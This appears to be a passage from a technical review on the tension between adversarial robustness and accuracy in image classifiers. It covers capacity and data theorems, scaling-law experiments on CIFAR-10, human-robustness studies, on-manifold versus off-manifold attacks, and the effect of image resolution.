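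The example proves that the gap in complexity can be enormous, but it isn't evidence that photographs have one. Nakkiran thought such a hard function was unlikely to occur in nature and suggested that g might only be too hard for networks of a certain size. People also recognise objects in a fraction of a second, so if they are robust, as assumed, robust recognition cannot need exponential time. Photographs may still contain "easy but fragile" features that let an ordinary classifier avoid the harder problem.

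### How large a robust network has to be

Later theorems expressed (C) in terms of the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that on the order of Nd parameters are enough to robustly classify N training points in d dimensions, but low robust error on new data can require a number exponential in d, even when a linear classifier separates the two classes. If the data lies on a surface of k dimensions, the number is exponential in k instead.

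A network large enough to memorise its training images robustly, but too small to be robust in general, would classify attacked training images accurately but attacked new images poorly. Schmidt and colleagues saw this pattern on CIFAR-10 and took it as a sign of too little data.

Robust fitting takes more parameters even when the goal is only to memorise the training set. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives bounds showing that the number needed rises well above that for ordinary fitting as the protected region around each point grows.

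von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measured robustness by the average straight-line distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. They proved that if a classifier with p parameters fits n noisy training points in d dimensions, its stability is at most on the order of √(p / nd). With about as many parameters as points, the boundary must pass close to typical inputs. Keeping it at a fixed distance takes about nd parameters, which for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, is about 150 million.

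That figure holds only under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a regular way, as on a sphere, and that no classifier in the class has zero error. It also applies only to networks that fit the training data better than any classifier in the class could do on new data. If images really occupy a lower-dimensional surface, d is the dimension of that surface and the requirement falls. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with the width of the network, as predicted, but the networks were trained in the ordinary way, and the fully connected ones reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The theorem also concerns fitting the training data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives partial results on the separate problem of how this relates to robust error on new data.

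### What happens with no limit on complexity

If (C) is right, the conflict should ease when the learner can use any classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson proved a result of this kind in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (October 2026). They compared the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier with that of the classifier with the lowest robust error. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the optimal boundary is smooth.

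The proof starts from a point, a distance D beyond the optimal boundary, where the robust classifier gives the less likely label. Correcting the label within a ball around that point gains accuracy in proportion to D, but loses accuracy to the attacker in proportion to ε divided by the ball's radius. If the optimal boundary has corners, the ball can be only about as large as D, so the correction improves accuracy under attack whenever D² is well above ε. If the boundary is smooth, there is room for a ball of fixed size, and the correction helps whenever D is well above ε. Since the classifier was already the best possible under attack, no correction can improve it, so D must be small.

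The theorem applies to two classes with continuous densities, where the more likely class becomes clearly more likely farther from the boundary. It limits how far the boundary moves but not how many errors the move causes. Its constants depend on the distribution and grow with the dimension, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 8/255 is a small budget for photographs.

Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two theorems are still compatible. In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, one feature takes only two values and so has no density. The attacker in that task can also move each weak feature by at least twice its mean, whereas the bound of Morris and colleagues is informative mainly when ε is small.

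Allowing more complex classifiers does not remove the shortage of data, because a learner still needs enough examples to choose among so many. The finite-sample proof requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 3/2 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, even C = 3/2 gives about 10^6,900 images, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes that every possible input has some chance of belonging to either class, which is hard to believe for classes as distinct as cats and trucks.

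### Model size and data in practice

Experiments show that network size affects robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies training images that larger networks learn to classify robustly and smaller ones do not, under the same training procedure. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images and captions. They adjusted the models' internal components to vary how complex a function the models tend to learn. After further training, the versions that favoured more complex functions withstood direct attacks better, while those that favoured simpler functions did better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

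The most systematic evidence on size and data together dates from 2024. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, their fitted formula for the loss reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

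where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and the other letters are constants. Enlarging the network shrinks only the first term, and adding images shrinks only the second. For a given amount of computation, the best choice is to increase both at about the same rate, with N growing as the 0.48 power of computation and D as the 0.52 power.

By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images beat that 267-million-parameter model by about one point of robust accuracy. The study's largest run used 300 million different synthetic images and reached 74%.

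Wu and colleagues later beat that record with a vision transformer, and one of their smaller experiments separates the effects of data and capacity more cleanly. They trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only the real CIFAR-10 images, it scored 77.2% on unaltered test images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine-tenths of the training images came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. The network was complex enough to reach the higher scores, so a lack of complexity cannot explain the lower ones. It also had about a third as many parameters as the earlier record holder, yet was slightly more robust after the full training schedule, so parameter count is a poor measure of the complexity that (C) refers to.

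A network that is too small limits both standard and robust accuracy, but capacity is not the only cause of either the accuracy loss or the robustness shortfall. The constant E in the formula suggests a further limit that neither larger networks nor more data would remove. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. This prediction extrapolates far beyond existing results, from networks with robust accuracies in the low seventies and below, and it assumes the same kind of network and training.

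### Are people robust?

To test whether the images caused the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. On average, they recognised about 64% of these images and about 25 percentage points more of the unaltered versions. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. With the language model GPT-4 as a fourth rater, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly matched their labels. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.5%.

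The study was small, with three raters from the research team. It also does not measure human robustness in the sense that Nakkiran's premise requires, because the attack was designed to fool the network. Nobody can compute the worst perturbation for a person, so human accuracy against an attacker who targets people could be much lower.

Robust networks do not classify as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but their average had to be close to half because only one of two disagreeing classifiers can match a given person. A fairer test used 17 other robust models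 that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. If human vision is the evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, today's robust networks are still some way from matching it.

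## Perturbations that leave the set of natural images: Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost any such list chosen at random looks like static. The manifold assumption is that natural images occupy a much smaller set, called the data manifold. Moving along the manifold changes a few meaningful properties, such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. Training on natural images includes no examples from outside the manifold, so it does little to determine a classifier's behaviour there.

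In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues proved that this can make a classifier vulnerable. In one of their examples, the inputs vary in only k of their d coordinates and are always zero in the rest. Training starts from small random weights and never changes the weights on the coordinates that are always zero. These leftover weights don't affect predictions on real data, and the classifier is as accurate as any could be. But an attacker who makes small changes to the unused coordinates can fool it on at least 95% of inputs. Setting the leftover weights to zero would stop this attack without reducing accuracy.

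In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele dispute that accuracy and robustness conflict. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, and argue that regular attacks push images off it, although an attacker can also stay on it. They argue that resisting on-manifold attacks amounts to being accurate, while resisting regular attacks has little to do with accuracy.

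Most of their experiments used small greyscale images. They built one dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter at random. Because they wrote the program that generates the images, they knew the manifold exactly. They had to approximate it for EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which the networks classified as male or female).

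### Regular attacks leave the manifold

For each regular adversarial example x̃ on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image on the manifold:

π(x̃) = dec(z̃), where z̃ minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂

Here dec is the generating program and z holds the six settings for shift, shear, scale and rotation, while the letter and typeface stay fixed. The generated image nearest to the adversarial example was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold. On EMNIST, Stutz, Hein and Schiele approximated the manifold around each image by the flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours and found the same result.

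The right angle is weak evidence by itself, because a random perturbation would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. With 6 manifold directions out of 784, a random perturbation has on average less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold, and with 50 directions about 6%. Stutz and colleagues also argued that attacks in particular should leave at nearly a right angle. If a network has learned its task well, its loss is low and nearly constant across the manifold near a given image. The gradient then has almost no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient has to leave it. The argument is weaker for networks that still make many mistakes.

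### Attacks that stay on the manifold

An on-manifold adversarial example has to fool the classifier f without changing what the image shows. Stutz and colleagues require that

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

where p is the true distribution of images and labels. The original label y must still be the most likely one for the altered image.

To find such examples, they perturbed the latent code z, the short list of numbers from which dec generates the image:

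max over ζ of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

They set η to 0.3. For the datasets without a known generating program, they trained VAE-GANs, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class so that the one for eights, for example, would produce only eights. The on-manifold attacks removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas regular attacks added patterns that look like noise. The on-manifold attacks were also much harder to carry out.

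Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary classification errors, since the altered image could have come from the data. To test this, they trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. On FONTS and EMNIST, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with test error as the training set grew. The two were less closely linked on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GAN's images were less like the ones networks actually misclassify. Some link is to be expected from the definition, but test error counts mistakes on randomly drawn images, while an attacker searches around each image for the worst case. A network that misclassifies few images can therefore still have errors close to many of the images it classifies correctly.

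If on-manifold examples are ordinary errors, training on them should improve standard accuracy. It did on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose manifolds are harder to approximate. Training on adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations, which need no VAE-GAN, restored the benefit on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In another experiment, which used a single VAE-GAN for all the classes, some of the altered images crossed into another class, and training on them made the networks slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

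### Regular attacks and test error

Stutz and colleagues found that the success rate of regular attacks hardly changed as more training data reduced the test error. They concluded that better accuracy does not make a network less robust, as long as its design and training method stay the same.

However, the networks had little room to become less robust. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). According to the supplement, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against fully connected networks, whatever their test error. It often succeeded at least 80% of the time on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. If an attack already succeeds on nearly every image when a network has seen only 250 examples, we can't tell from its success rate whether a better-trained network is more fragile.

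The ceiling probably does not explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears with weaker attacks. Attacks limited in ℓ2 distance succeeded less often, but still at a roughly constant rate. The same was true on FONTS and EMNIST when the attacker built the examples against one network and tried them on another, though these results were noisier and the attacks sometimes succeeded less than 10% of the time.

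Even so, the experiment does not test the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which limits how accurate a robust classifier can be. The networks with a flat attack success rate were not robust, and the rate clearly depended on test error only under adversarial training.

### Why robust training would cost accuracy

Stutz and colleagues did find that adversarial training lowered accuracy on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. They thought this happened because regular adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold. An adversarially trained network has to learn both the task and how to handle noise-like patterns that natural images never contain. This is a harder problem, so it should require more data, as Schmidt and colleagues had argued. On FONTS, adversarial training with 1.5 to 2 times as many images reached the same accuracy as ordinary training.

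The robust network in this comparison had more data than the ordinary one, so the result does not show that the gap closes when both have the same amount. CIFAR-10 also seems much harder than FONTS, since the robust model of Carmon and colleagues did not match an ordinary network trained on the original set, even with eleven times as many images. When Stutz and colleagues combined regular and on-manifold adversarial training, they gained accuracy but lost robustness, so some trade-off remained in their own experiments.

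### Does the attacker change the true label?

Stutz and colleagues also objected to the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and d weak features each correlate weakly with it. They argued that the attacker in this task changes the true label, so the altered inputs are not adversarial examples.

The log-odds show how large the change is. They are the natural logarithm of the probability of class +1 divided by that of class −1, given the features. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, in the direction it indicates. A weak feature with value xᵢ contributes 2ηxᵢ. For an example of class +1 with η = 3/√d, the weak features together contribute on average

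2η · dη = 2dη² = 18

with a standard deviation of 6. The attacker subtracts 2η from each weak feature, which changes the average from +18 to −18. Even if the strong feature correctly indicates +1, the total typically falls from about +21 to −15, which means odds of about three million to one in favour of −1. Only about 0.6% of these examples would still look more like +1 after the attack.

If changes that alter the true label do not count as attacks, the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes between scoring a classifier against the altered input's true label and scoring it against the original input's true label. Under the first rule, a classifier that always gives the true label has no adversarial errors. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found arises under the second rule. Suggala and colleagues proved more generally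 that if the attacker may not change the most likely label, the most accurate classifier also minimizes the sum of standard and adversarial error, however much weight the adversarial error gets.

The reply is that the threat model of Tsipras and colleagues fixes the label by the original input, before the attack. This fits the usual worry about attacks on photographs. A photograph of a cat with a pattern added is still a photograph of a cat, even if most unaltered images with the same pixel statistics show dogs. The log-odds above describe unaltered data, so they are not a reliable guide when someone may have tampered with the input. Stutz and colleagues acknowledged that their objection depends on their definition and that other definitions may lead to different conclusions. Researchers still use their definition. For example, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and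 Locality* (2025) also counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it keeps the true label.

For photographs, the choice of definition matters only if the budget is large enough to change what an image shows. Suggala and colleagues proved that even under the usual definition, accuracy and robustness don't conflict if practically no input lies within ε of a point where a different label is more likely. If this condition fails, putting enough weight on robustness always lowers accuracy. They illustrated this with two square regions separated by a gap of 2, where 30% of the labels in each region were wrong. Robust training kept the error at 30%, the lowest possible, for budgets up to 1, but larger budgets could raise it.

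Stutz, Hein and Schiele cited a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails the condition for budgets above 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. They considered the question open at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that some attacked test images no longer clearly fitted their labels, which suggests that a minority of images fail the condition even at that budget.

### On-manifold attacks on photographs

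Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tried on-manifold attacks on harder datasets, using generative models to approximate the manifold. They trained networks in four ways and measured accuracy on unaltered images and under each kind of attack:

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Regular attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
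| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regular adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | On-manifold adversarial | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Regular adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | On-manifold adversarial | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

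Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. The ImageNet results support Stutz and colleagues. On-manifold training raised standard accuracy by 3.4 points, and the network trained against both attacks was more accurate than the ordinary network and nearly as robust as the one given regular adversarial training. But on CIFAR-10, on-manifold training lowered standard accuracy by almost 13 points. The generative model may be the cause, since Xiao and colleagues noted that its altered images can be far from the originals. For the same reason, the attacks in the two columns are not equally strong.

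Xiao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by limiting both kinds of attack to the same ℓ2 distance. They restricted one attack to the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most, and another to the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 12% accuracy under the first attack and 22% under the second. Attacks along the directions in which natural images vary were therefore more effective, whereas Stutz and colleagues had suggested that leaving the manifold should be the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier. However, 500 straight directions only crudely approximate a curved manifold.

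Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy by making a network ignore useful changes along the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that robust networks are more resistant to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. They also proved that the best possible classifier responds only to the parts of an image that carry information about its label. An ideal robust network would therefore ignore off-manifold changes but stay sensitive to the on-manifold changes that distinguish the classes. Adversarial training protects against changes up to a fixed size in every direction, so if that size is large, the network could learn to ignore some of the useful changes too. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy differently.

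### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample from it, they started with random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then estimated the number of dimensions that the samples occupy with the participation ratio:

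(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and equals the total number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

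A set that nearly fills the space of images passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simple model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the set is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With D = 3,072, the distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for one that has all 3,072 dimensions.

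Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy fell as the measured dimension rose. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, and most of their samples looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in a few classes with unusually low dimension.

Salvatore and colleagues think that leaving the data manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues also found them on the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues' account covers both kinds, since a set that comes close to every image can be reached by moving along the manifold or off it.

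However, the correlation with robustness is partly a result of how dimension is measured. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to become confident about a noise image, so its samples remain almost the same random noise they started as, and random noise varies in every direction. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on test images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold excludes most natural images from their sets. The study also measured how dimension relates to robust accuracy, but not how much standard accuracy a network loses when it is made robust.

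### Larger images

If off-manifold directions are the problem, larger images should make it worse, because extra pixels add many such directions without changing the picture's content. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) tested the effect of resolution by shrinking the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks on three datasets. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

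Between the smallest and largest sizes, this change per pixel fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for the task of identifying which AI image generator made a picture. The number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the total squared change still grew, by a factor of roughly 2 to 7 depending on the dataset. But the change per pixel would have stayed the same if each extra pixel had merely copied an old one, so the networks did become more fragile in this sense.

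Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated, at sizes up to 96 × 96, how much of the space of possible images each class occupies. The share shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. This fits the manifold assumption and undermines theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, because those theorems assume that each class is spread widely over the space. Robust classifiers for large images may therefore be possible, even though the networks in the study became easier to fool. The researchers did not determine whether the geometry of the images or the design of the networks caused this.
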